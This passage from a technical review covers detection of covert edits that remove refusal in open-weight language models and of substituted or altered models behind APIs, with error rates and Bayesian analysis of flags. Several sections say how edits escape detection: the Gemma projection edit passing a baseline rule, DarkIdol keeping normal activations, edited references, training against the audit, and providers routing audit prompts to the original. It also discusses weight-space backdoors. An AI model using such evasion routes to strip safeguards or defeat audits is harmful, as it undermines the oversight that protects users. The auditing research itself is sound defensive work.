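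The individual scores are also imprecise. Messenger resampled the 16 prompt pairs 1,000 times to see how much the separation depends on the choice of prompts. The resulting 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4, about as large as the pass threshold, and 26 of the 42 intervals (14 models and three contrasts) included that threshold. High scores also tend to be exaggerated, because AMS chooses the direction and measures the separation on the same prompts. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 8.37, above its own interval of 3.64–7.95. Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead. Judged by that figure, five of the seven instruct models would not pass on harmful content.

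### Modifications that AMS detects and misses

Messenger sorts the modified models into four classes according to what happened to their activations.

**Training removal.** Base models have had no safety training, and the Dolphin models were trained on data without refusals. Both kinds of model have a separation below 1.5, and Messenger reports that both modes detect them.

The standard projection edit reduced the separation in Llama from 5.67 to 3.33 and greatly changed the direction between harmful and harmless requests. At one layer, the new direction's cosine similarity with the original was only 0.30. Both modes flag the edited model.

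The person who edited Gemma 2 9B adapted the method to the model's extra normalisation layers. The edit hardly changed the separation at any layer, so trying other layers didn't help. The direction turned only moderately, with an average cosine similarity of 0.84 and a minimum of 0.70.

Messenger counts the Gemma edit as a success for baseline mode, but the reported similarity of 0.83 and change in separation of about 15% are both within the stated limits. The rule as written would therefore pass the edited model, which complied with all 20 harmful requests. A stricter limit would catch it, but Messenger didn't test baseline mode on any harmless derivatives, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. It could be high, since a distilled model in Xu and Sheng's experiments had a refusal-vector similarity of only 0.53–0.63 with most of its relatives.

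DarkIdol is a behavioural fine-tune, not a closed-form edit, but it shows that normal activations don't prove that a model still refuses. Its separation stayed between 4.01 and 5.45 at every layer Messenger examined, and its direction was intact, so neither mode detects the change. Its maker has not published the training procedure, but Messenger suspects that training mainly affected the last layers or the choice of output words. Another possibility, suggested by the separate harmfulness direction, is that the model still represents harmful requests differently but no longer uses that information to refuse.

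The test used only one model for each class except training removal, so it doesn't show how common these outcomes are. However, quantisation has little effect on AMS. In an earlier test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, storing the weights in eight or four bits changed the separation by at most 4.4%.

### The activation gap

Hurtado measures the refusal signal along the reference model's own refusal direction and combines the result with a measurement of the weights. The auditor runs 500 pairs of prompts through a trusted reference, with the harmful and harmless prompts in each pair starting with the same verb. The average difference at each layer, scaled to length 1, gives that layer's refusal direction r. For any model, the gap is

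gap = average over the middle layers of rᵀ(average harmful vector − average harmless vector)

and the activation gap ratio compares the candidate with the reference:

ρ = gap(candidate) / gap(reference)

Suppose the reference model's activations average 9 along r on harmful prompts and 3 on harmless ones, a gap of 6. If the candidate's averages are 4.0 and 3.4, its gap is 0.6 and ρ is 0.6/6 = 0.1. An intact model scores near 1, and a model that has lost the signal scores near 0. Dividing by the reference's gap makes scores comparable across model families whose activations differ in size.

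After an edit of strength α to every residual writer, the gap ratio ρ should be about 1 − α. This is approximate because the edit also changes the inputs to later layers. An edit at α = 0.5 gives a ratio of about 0.5, and an edit at α = 1.5 gives about −0.5. Both edits leave the weights with equally weak outputs along r, but the sign of ρ distinguishes them.

The weight measurement is the rank-one energy share from the earlier section on comparing weights, averaged over the attention output and MLP down-projection matrices in the middle layers. Hurtado standardizes the energy share and the gap ratio by subtracting each one's average over a set of known models and dividing by its standard deviation, then combines them into one score. The score is high when the gap ratio is unusually low, the energy share is unusually high, or both.

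For illustration, suppose the known models have an average gap ratio of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and an average energy share of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A candidate with a ratio of 0.1 and a share of 0.9 scores

(0.5 − 0.1)/0.4 + (0.9 − 0.6)/0.3 = 1 + 1 = 2

A harmless merged adapter might have the same energy share but a ratio of 0.9. It would score −1 + 1 = 0.

### Data and labels

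Hurtado compiled a registry of 273 public checkpoints from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek. To score a checkpoint, Hurtado downloaded all its weights, generated answers for a guard model to judge and ran the audit, all on a single workstation with 64 GB of memory. Hurtado scored 71 checkpoints before the computing budget ran out. The results didn't affect which checkpoints were scored, but the workstation's limited memory probably skewed the selection towards smaller models.

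Hurtado stripped any reasoning text from each checkpoint's answers to harmful prompts, then used the guard model, Qwen3Guard, to check the answers for refusals. It classified 57 of the 71 checkpoints as uncensored, and Hurtado excluded the other 14 because they still refused. Hurtado instead labelled the 37 harmless models from their published descriptions: 26 were instruction fine-tunes, nine were merges and two were instruct versions of base models. A second guard model, which classified answers by whether they were harmful instead of whether they were refusals, gave the same result as the first on 55 of the 59 checkpoints whose answers Hurtado had saved.

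Leaving out the 14 models makes sense for a test of lost refusal, but the detection rates then apply only to edits that worked. A model that still refuses most requests after a partial edit wouldn't be among the 57.

### Measured error rates

The combined score separated the uncensored models from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.95, higher than either signal alone. Hurtado tested how well a threshold transfers by choosing it on all but one model family and applying it to the family left out.

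| Test | AUROC | Detection rate, held-out families | False positive rate, held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |
| Activation gap ratio | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Rank-one energy share | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| AMS, baseline mode | 0.66 | 42% | 20% |
| AMS, absolute mode | Not reported | 35% | 6% |

With so few models, the rates are uncertain. The combined score's 95% intervals are 81–96% for the detection rate and 3–22% for the false positive rate. The abstract mentions four missed models alongside the held-out results, but a detection rate of 90% would mean about six misses. The count of four comes from a threshold chosen on all the models at once, which detected 93% of the uncensored models and flagged 14% of the harmless ones.

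With the threshold chosen on all the models, the test raised five false alarms, on three of the 26 fine-tunes and two of the nine merges. These numbers are too small to support Hurtado's claim that the errors concentrate in merges. Hurtado's version of AMS's baseline mode seems to compare only the separations, not the directions, so the low figures in the table may understate what the full version can do.

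### Which edits each signal misses

At a cutoff of 0.5, the gap ratio alone detected 63% of the uncensored models and flagged 14% of the harmless ones. It can miss an edit that removes refusal along several directions, as Heretic does, because it measures only one direction per layer. At the same cutoff, the energy share detected 90% of the uncensored models but flagged 22% of the harmless ones.

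The energy share can also miss an edit that removes several directions. If an edit removes k directions with equal effect, the strongest holds 1/k of the energy, so with three directions the share falls to 0.33, below the cutoff. Hurtado reports that the energy share stayed high for the Heretic models, which suggests that one direction usually dominates. The four misses at the threshold chosen on all the models were ordinary projection edits.

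Hurtado also removed a direction perpendicular to the main refusal direction. The gap ratio stayed at 0.99, correctly indicating that the model still refused harmful requests. The energy share was 1.0, which showed only that someone had edited the weights, though Hurtado presents this as a case where the weights reveal something the activations don't. When Hurtado removed the main refusal direction instead, the model gave unsafe answers to 75% of the harmful prompts and the gap ratio fell to about zero.

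The evidence on quantised copies is incomplete. None of Hurtado's harmless models were quantised, and the earlier estimate of the energy share for a projection edit stored in four bits was only about 6%. That would put the weight signal far below its cutoff even though the edit is still present. Quantisation should affect the gap ratio less, judging by Messenger's results for quantised Llama, but the auditor would have to rely on it almost entirely unless they first quantised the reference in the same way.

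The choice of prompts also determines which kinds of refusal the audit can test. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated separate refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts, including unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4–0.6. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals of unsafe requests, but the models still declined 30–50% of requests in several other categories. Hurtado's prompts cover only harmful requests, so an edit that stops a model from saying that a question lacks information could leave the gap ratio near 1.

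### Reasoning models

Hurtado reads activations at the last token of the prompt. An ordinary chat model begins its answer immediately after that token, so it must have computed whether to refuse by then. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, and can compute whether to refuse while writing it.

Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains, so the prompt alone often didn't determine whether the model refused. In one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning could determine the answer. Given a request about identity theft, the model complied almost every time if its reasoning started by working on the problem as its own, and refused every time if it started by noting that someone was asking for this.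 In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied the same DeepSeek-distilled Llama model and found that refusal depends on both the activations and the written reasoning. Changing the activations reversed 39% of refusals with the original chain of thought in place and 70% with it removed. A normal or abnormal activation reading at the end of the prompt is therefore only partial evidence of what the model will do.

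Reading the activations later can mislead an auditor too. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes reasoning models whose refusal signal stays strong during reasoning but drops sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. An auditor who measured the signal halfway through would find it intact, and the model might still comply. To cover both cases, the auditor would have to record activations from the prompt to the start of the answer, and run each prompt several times because the reasoning varies. Hurtado leaves this kind of test as an open problem.

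In Hurtado's data, the energy share compensated for the weaker activation signal in reasoning models. The labels for these models are less certain, though, because the guard model did not receive their reasoning. If refusal takes place in the reasoning, the guard model's labels may be wrong about whether it has been removed.

### Strengthened refusal

A model whose developer has made it refuse more can also trigger the weight signal. Hurtado applied a refusal-strengthening method to an edited model. The model then refused every harmful request, compared with 12% without it, but its energy share was still 1.0. Hurtado also tried counting the energy share only when the strongest direction lined up with refusal, but this didn't help because strengthening refusal changes the weights along the same direction as removing it.

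The gap ratio should distinguish the two cases. With the illustrative averages used earlier, a strengthened model with a gap ratio of 1.2 and an energy share of 1.0 would score about −0.4, well below the edited model's 2. However, Hurtado doesn't report combined scores for strengthened models, and the 37 harmless models include none. The false positive rate may therefore be higher than 11% in a collection that contains them. An auditor who gets a high combined score should check both parts, because a high energy share with a gap ratio near or above 1 doesn't point to lost refusal.

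### Dependence on a trusted reference

Both of Hurtado's signals compare the candidate with a reference, so the audit fails if the declared reference is itself an edited model. For example, suppose two edited siblings have gap ratios of 0.10 and 0.14 when measured against the clean original. Measured against the second sibling, the first has a ratio of about 0.10/0.14 = 0.71, so it looks intact. The weight difference also shrinks, because both siblings contain much the same edit. Hurtado tested two checkpoints this way and got ratios of 0.69 and 0.73, and the audit flagged neither. If the reference is the candidate itself, the weight difference is zero and the gap ratio is exactly 1.

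Using the wrong clean sibling as the reference by accident does much less harm. In the Qwen3 example from the section on comparing weights, Hurtado used the base model as the reference, and the audit still detected the edit. This is only one case, and Hurtado gives no gap ratio for it. The mistake may affect the activation signal more, because a base model has had no refusal training and the gap ratio may therefore have a small denominator. In Messenger's tests, the separation was 0.69 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 5.67 for the instruct version.

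Hurtado recommends that auditors reject any reference the uploader supplies and use one whose origin they can verify through a publisher's signed hash or hardware attestation. Hurtado also suggests auditing the declared reference itself, but has not tested this. Doing so would require either another trusted reference or an absolute test such as AMS, which the edited Gemma passed. Even with a trusted reference, a model can pass the audit and still comply with harmful requests if its owner trains it against the audit. Hurtado showed this with one small Qwen model.

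## Testing a model that can only be queried

Many people use an open-weight model that a provider runs for them, through an API (application programming interface) or inside a product. They can't hash the model's files, compare its weights with the original's or read its activations. But they may be able to run a trusted copy of the original elsewhere, send both models the same prompts and look for differences in the responses.

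Two copies of one model rarely produce identical text, because most services pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Outputs can differ even with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several services and to local copies of the same models, all with greedy decoding, and the outputs never matched exactly. They attribute this to differences in hardware and software. An auditor therefore needs a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

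### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed the test that several later studies use as a yardstick. For two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then computes the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = (average count within the reference sample) + (average count within the service's sample) − 2 × (average count between the samples)

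Suppose the trusted copy answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the service answers "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Within each sample, the two answers share two words. Between the samples, two of the four pairs share one word and the other two share none, so the average is 0.5. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both samples came from one distribution, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero. The auditor shuffles the answers between the samples many times and recomputes the MMD each time to find out how large a value chance can produce.

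The test detected quantised and watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false positive rate of 5%, using 25 prompts and about ten 50-token answers to each. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a single model served by one provider, for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from Meta's weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, but their answers also seemed less varied than the original models'. Either a sampling setting or a change to the weights could explain that.

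Cai and colleagues found the test much weaker in harder cases. It detected quantisation of smaller models less than 20% of the time. When only 20% of the answers came from a quantised copy of a larger model, its detection rate was no higher than its false positive rate.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor runs the same prompt through the authentic model many times, then ranks the service's answer among the results by how typical each is of that model. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank.

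Both methods have trouble with honest providers, who choose their own temperature (the setting that controls randomness), penalties for repetition, system prompts and numerical precision. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test around this problem. It has three steps:

1. The auditor runs the claimed model on each answer and measures how surprising the answer is, in standard deviations from what is typical.
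2. The auditor finds the one temperature that centres these scores for the whole batch, which absorbs most changes that affect every answer.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. The threshold comes from running the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

The test's false positive rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary honest endpoints. When 10% of the answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests, with thresholds set to tolerate the same configurations, detected nothing in the main trials.

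Mei and colleagues didn't test edited models. Their hardest case was the previous release of the claimed model. In one deployment with long answers, their test detected that release at most 7% of the time, even when the release supplied a quarter of the answers. An edited copy is probably closer to the original than a previous release is, at least on ordinary prompts, so the test would probably miss many edits.

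### Comparing token probabilities

Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These contain much more information than the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a service the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They repeat this several times, average each token's log probability, and compare the averages with those from another date or another service. If one token's average moves from −0.20 to −0.26 and another's from −2.1 to −1.9, the score is the average size of the two changes, (0.06 + 0.20)/2 = 0.13. Shuffling the replies between the two sets again shows how large a score chance can produce.

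On 290 altered copies of five small models, the method had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. Hourly monitoring cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with any method because it changed the weights much less.

None of the 290 copies had a closed-form edit, but the method did detect pruning of about one weight in a thousand. Deleting that many weights at random removes about 0.1% of the sum of a matrix's squared weights, and the projection edit in the earlier calculation removes 0.024%, so the method may also detect a projection edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream. It probably can't detect a fact edit, because its prompt, the letter "x", is unrelated to the fact's subject.

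Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) achieves similar sensitivity from text alone by using "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two top tokens are tied. At a temperature of 0.1, a change to the weights that raises one tied token's score by 0.1 makes that token appear 73% of the time instead of half the time. The same change would have no visible effect on an ordinary prompt with a clear favourite.

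A stricter test is possible if the provider cooperates. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider commits to exact weights, precision, sampling settings and a random seed. The verifier recomputes the outputs and checks whether they differ from the provider's by more than numerical noise.

| Test | What the service must provide | What the auditor must have |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Several answers per prompt at a known temperature | Answers from a trusted copy |
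| *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* | One answer per prompt | The authentic weights |
| Mei and colleagues | One answer per prompt, at any ordinary settings | The authentic weights |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | Earlier readings or a trusted copy |
| Border inputs | A few tokens of text | Earlier readings |
| *DiFR* | Answers, exact settings and the seed | The authentic weights |

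Tests that compare a service with its own past can't detect an edit that was there from the first reading.

### Broad and narrow edits

Suppose an edit changes the answers to a share f of the prompts an auditor might send. One random prompt misses the edit with probability 1 − f, and n independent prompts all miss it with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

For an edit that removes refusal, f is large if the auditor sends harmful requests. If the refusal rate falls from 95% to 10%, the edit changes at least 85% of the outcomes, and the chance that it changes none of the outcomes on three prompts is at most 0.15³, or about 0.3%. A single compliant answer is weak evidence of an edit because the original also complies 5% of the time. Comparing refusal counts gives stronger evidence, since out of 30 prompts the original would refuse about 28 and the edited model about three.

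The drop in refusals is often smaller. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested 42 edited models, 32 with one or more refusal directions removed and ten edited by an optimisation method. According to an automatic judge, the ten unedited originals refused 80% of harmful prompts on average and the edited models 32%. Thirty prompts are still enough to detect a gap of that size. If the auditor flags any service that refuses 17 or fewer, the test wrongly flags about 0.3% of unedited models and misses about 0.15% of edited ones.

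Now suppose an edit alters the answer to one prompt in 100,000. The chance that 10,000 random prompts all miss it is

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

For a 95% chance of detection, the chance of missing the edit has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f = 300,000

At the prices Mei and colleagues paid for API access, 300,000 prompts would cost about $10 to $230. Recognising the altered answers is the bigger obstacle. If an automatic comparison with a trusted copy wrongly flags 0.1% of unchanged answers, the auditor must sort through about 300 false alarms to find about three real differences.

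Tests that average over all prompts do even worse. The edit moves the average by roughly f, while the noise over n prompts shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the auditor needs on the order of 1/f² prompts, or ten billion. A pass is therefore very weak evidence against narrow edits. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial services, warns against treating a pass as a certificate of faithful serving, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

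An auditor who suspects an edit to a particular subject or fact can raise f by asking only about that. If they suspect an edit about space history, and one question in 200 on that subject would trigger it (f = 1/200), about 600 questions give a 95% chance of detection. If they suspect an edit about the moon landing itself, like the one in the *PoisonGPT* demonstration, f is close to 1 and a few differently worded questions are enough. These figures assume that the suspicion is right. If there is only a 20% chance that the edit concerns space history, asking more questions about space history cannot raise the overall chance of detection above 20%.

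### Other causes of a difference

A detected difference doesn't identify an edit, because many ordinary changes to a service also affect its output.

Mei and colleagues' test did not flag endpoints with weights quantised to 4 bits when the answers were short. With long answers, it flagged four such Gemma endpoints in 2% to 36% of audits.

**System prompts.** One endpoint openly added its own system prompt to every request. The same test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

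**Sampling and reasoning settings.** *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that an 80-query audit flagged a small change in temperature 8% of the time and a different base model 78% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence that the audit responds to the model and not to its settings. But the audit also flagged a change in reasoning effort 61% of the time, so a provider could easily trigger a flag just by lowering the reasoning effort.

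**Moderation filters.** A separate program may block harmful requests before the model receives them. Such a filter can make an edited model appear to refuse normally, and removing it can make an unedited model look edited. Refusals that always use exactly the same words suggest a filter.

Chauvin and Le Merrer's team monitored 189 endpoints over more than four months and found 37 suspected unannounced changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same but belonged to different tokens, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

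An auditor with a trusted copy can test some of these explanations by quantising the copy, adding a likely system prompt or changing the temperature, and checking whether the difference disappears. If the difference is in refusals, the auditor can also compare the service with publicly available edited copies of the same model. If the service's answers match an edited copy better than the original under every plausible setting, an edit becomes much more likely. A dishonest provider can still defeat this comparison by recognising audit prompts and sending them to the original model.

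### Side effects on benchmarks

An edit that removes refusal can also affect unrelated abilities, so it might be detectable from ordinary benchmark scores. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, applied three editing tools to three models and measured the change on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Original score | Change with Heretic | Change with the other two tools |
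|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | −4.5 points | −1.0 and −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | −0.2 points | −0.9 and −0.2 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9% | −18.8 points | +1.5 and −0.4 |

The loss of 18.8 points is far too large to be due to chance, but only one tool caused it, and only on one model. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 1.8. Seven of the nine changes are within one standard error of zero. Scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense fell by at most 1.6 points.

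Young's 2026 study found similarly irregular effects. Across the 42 edited models, average scores on five benchmarks changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points, and Young treats differences of one or two points as noise. Harmless changes can shift scores by as much. When Cai and colleagues stored Llama 3 8B in eight bits, its GSM8K score fell by 3.8 points, though that score also varied a lot between runs.

Benchmark scores are poor evidence of an edit, because even a low score has many other possible causes. But an auditor who knows the provider's exact settings can treat a large, repeatable drop in score as a reason to investigate further.

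The 2026 study found a much more regular side effect in refusals of 350 harmless prompts, which fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models. The one exception was an edit that had failed to remove refusal. An auditor could look for this drop without sending harmful requests, which some services block. But a developer may reduce needless refusals deliberately, so the drop needs the same checks as any other difference.

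### Attested hardware

A provider can also offer evidence that doesn't depend on comparing answers by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the environment starts, the hardware measures the loaded software and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote user can check the signature and compare the measurement with the expected one.

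Confidential computing can now run with little loss of speed on well-configured chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a throughput loss of about 1–3% on well-configured NVIDIA B200 chips, but 30–40% with standard software settings. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology. Cai and colleagues reported a loss of 2.9% on an older H100 chip handling 64 requests at once, and 15% when it handled one at a time.

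Neither study tested whether the protection withstands an attack. Users have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider. The measurement has to cover the weight files as well as the program. The user also needs the correct hash for those files, for example from the publisher's signature, because the hardware will correctly attest to edited weights if the provider loads them.

### Cryptographic proofs

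A cryptographic proof can show that a given set of weights produced a given answer, without the user having to trust the provider's hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that is computed from all the weights and binds the provider to them. Each proof then shows that the committed weights produced the answer from the prompt.

Until recently, proving a model's run was very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one run of Llama 2 7B with zkLLM, an earlier system. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, a model over four times as large, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, which costs 6.4 cents at public prices. The proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, occupies 135 MiB and takes at least 19 seconds to check on one processor core. This is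 practical for an auditor's spot checks but not for every message in a chat service.

Solberg's proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. This version's most likely token matches that of the original 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. Serving it therefore changes the output noticeably, and the tests described earlier might flag a provider who made the change for an honest reason.

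The proof shows that the provider used the weights it committed to, but not that those weights are the publisher's. For an open-weight model, anyone can check this by running Solberg's conversion on the original checkpoint, recomputing the commitment and comparing it with the provider's. An edited model would give a different commitment.

The user can't recompute the commitment for a closed model. Solberg's proofs would also reveal the weights gradually, over about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes, keeps the weights hidden and has proved runs of a model with 400 billion weights. By default, each of its proofs checks a single token. Because the weights are hidden, the user has to rely on the publisher to say which commitment belongs to the unedited model.

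## How much a flag or a clean result proves

The chance that a flagged model is edited depends on the test's error rates and on how common edited models are among those tested. Suppose a platform screens 1,000 uploads, 10 of them covertly edited, using a test with the 90% detection rate and 11% false positive rate that Hurtado measured for the combined weight and activation audit. The test flags 9 of the 10 edited models and about 109 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 118 flagged models are edited, so about 8% of the flags are right.

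Now suppose the auditor tests only models already under suspicion, for example because users have reported that they answer requests the originals refuse. If 500 of 1,000 such models are edited, the test flags 450 of them and 55 of the 500 harmless ones, so 89% of the flags are right.

Bayes' rule covers both cases:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of a result if the model is edited, divided by the chance of that result if the model is harmless. The ratio is 0.90/0.11, or about 8.2, for a flag, and 0.10/0.89, or about 0.11, for a clean result.

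| Share of tested models that are edited | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged models that are edited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 3% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 48% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 89% | 10% |

The same test can therefore be suitable for triage but not for automatic rejection. In the first example, a reviewer who examines only the flagged models checks 118 instead of 1,000 and still sees 9 of the 10 edited ones. A platform that rejected every flagged upload would block 109 unedited models to stop 9 edited ones. For this reason, Hurtado recommends manually reviewing flagged models rather than blocking their release.

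If 1% of uploads are edited, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the flags to be right, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be right. Axelsson (1999) made the same point about software that detects network intrusions. Real intrusions are so rare that the false alarm rate limits how useful the software is, and that rate may have to be as low as 1 in 100,000.

A good AUROC can hide this problem. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an artificial example with a class ratio of 1 to 100. The ROC curve looks excellent, but too many of the alarms are false for the detector to be practical in many security uses.

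The 8% share of correct flags would be about 4% or 24% at the ends of Hurtado's confidence intervals for the two error rates. Nobody knows how common covert edits are, either. 10a Labs counted 12,182 uncensored models, merges and compressed copies on Hugging Face, about 0.4% of the 2.9 million models that the site hosted in July 2026 according to Bin Adil and Aamir. But that count tends to miss models whose uploaders don't disclose the edits.

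### Why harmless changes trigger weight tests

A weight test measures the size and shape of a change, and harmless training can produce much the same size and shape as malicious training. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the original Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with three altered copies, one with a harmless adaptation and two with backdoors. The test measures how much each row of each matrix changed and converts this to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average row. It flags a model if any row scores above 3 or if the change is concentrated in a few directions.

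| Altered copy | Matrices changed | Highest z-score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless merged LoRA | 196 | 14.08 | Yes |
| Backdoor trained with a merged LoRA | 196 | 14.64 | Yes |
| Backdoor written into three MLP matrices | 3 | 20.43 | Yes |

The two LoRA copies look alike because they share a training method. Both adapters had rank 16 and changed all seven large matrices in each of the model's 28 layers. Rank 16 limits the change in each matrix to at most 16 directions, so the rows most involved in those directions change far more than the rest, whatever the training examples were about.

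The threshold of 3 is also low for matrices of this size. If the row changes followed a bell curve, about four rows in a matrix with 3,072 rows would exceed 3 by chance. A threshold of 14.3 would separate the two LoRA copies, but with only one model of each kind, there is no reason to expect it to work on a third. Tanveer notes that a z-score is not a probability of malicious intent.

Tanveer's scanner can also work without the original, by trying unusual tokens and examining the model's activations and answers. In a set of 22 models, it rated four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also rated all 17 clean models "suspicious", so in this set a "suspicious" rating has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which makes a backdoor less likely.

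None of the 17 clean models received the stronger rating, but 17 are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 16%, and Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on models from the same set. The scanner also gives that rating only to models whose answers contain something like a command to run a program. A GPT-2 model with a ROME-style edit, whose weight difference had rank one, was rated only "suspicious", as the clean models were.

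### Combining evidence without counting it twice

An auditor can multiply the likelihood ratios of two results if the results are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other among edited models or among harmless ones. Running the same audit twice doesn't qualify, because the second run only repeats the first. If the first result has a likelihood ratio of 8.2, it raises the chance of an edit from 1% to 8%, and the second run leaves it at 8%. Multiplying 8.2 by 8.2 would give 67 and wrongly raise the chance to 40%.

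Most double counting is less obvious. Tanveer's scanner found six tokens in one backdoored model that each led to a request to open the calculator, but Tanveer counts them as one observation because they come from the same model. The main kinds of evidence in an audit overlap in similar ways.

| Evidence | What it adds | Where it overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A claim to check | Little overlap with the technical tests |
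| File hash | Whether the file differs at all | Any weight difference already implies a mismatch |
| Weight difference | Where the change is and what shape it has | Energy share, shared directions and row z-scores all describe the same difference |
| Activations | Whether the model still separates harmful from harmless requests internally | A loss of refusal often affects behaviour too |
| Behaviour | Whether the model still refuses | The same loss often affects activations |

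The safest way to combine overlapping tests is to measure the combination's error rates on models known to be edited or unedited. Hurtado's 90% and 11% were measured this way. The two combined signals have a correlation of −0.41 across all the models, because edited models tend to have a low activation gap ratio and a high energy share. An auditor who already has the combined score shouldn't multiply in the weight or activation result again.

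The value of a behavioural follow-up depends on whether it is independent of the audit. Suppose the auditor sends 30 harmful prompts to each of the 118 flagged models and applies the rule from the previous section, which wrongly flags about 0.3% of unedited models and misses about 0.15% of edited ones. If the two tests are independent, nearly all 9 edited models will fail the follow-up, along with, on average, fewer than one of the 109 harmless ones. More than 95% of the models that fail both tests would then be edited models.

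But some harmless fine-tunes lose part of their refusal as a side effect of training, and that may be why the audit flagged them. If one in ten of the 109 lost refusal this way, about 11 of them also fail the follow-up, and only 45% of the models that fail both tests have a covert edit. The prompts show only that refusal is weaker, so the auditor has to go back to the weight difference to find out how it happened.

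A test that the auditor couldn't run has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged. Bin Adil and Aamir's lineage tool follows a cautious version of this rule. If it can't compute a measure, it fills in the average for unrelated models, so the missing value can't make two models look related.

### From "changed" to "concealed on purpose"

Strong evidence for one conclusion may not support a further one. Forensic scientists face the same problem with DNA, which may show whose cells are on an object but not how they got there. The International Society for Forensic Genetics warns against using a likelihood ratio for the source of DNA to support a claim about what someone did. It also advises choosing which explanations to compare before seeing the results, so that the results don't influence the choice.

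| Conclusion | Evidence needed | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody changed the weights | A difference from an authenticated original | Format conversion, quantisation, comparison with the wrong release |
| Somebody edited them without training | A formula that reproduces the difference to within rounding | A trained low-rank adapter |
| The edit removed a particular function | The function works in the original, fails in the candidate and returns when the auditor reverses the edit | Other changes to the weights, a different chat template or system prompt |
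| Somebody concealed the edit on purpose | A false statement by someone who knew about the edit | Poor documentation, an uploader who didn't know |

A low-rank difference is not enough to show that the weights were edited without training, as Tanveer's harmless adapter shows. To identify a projection edit, the auditor needs the tighter match described earlier, in which the original matrix predicts the input side of the difference. If the candidate has had further training, the formula will explain only part of the difference, and the auditor should say how much.

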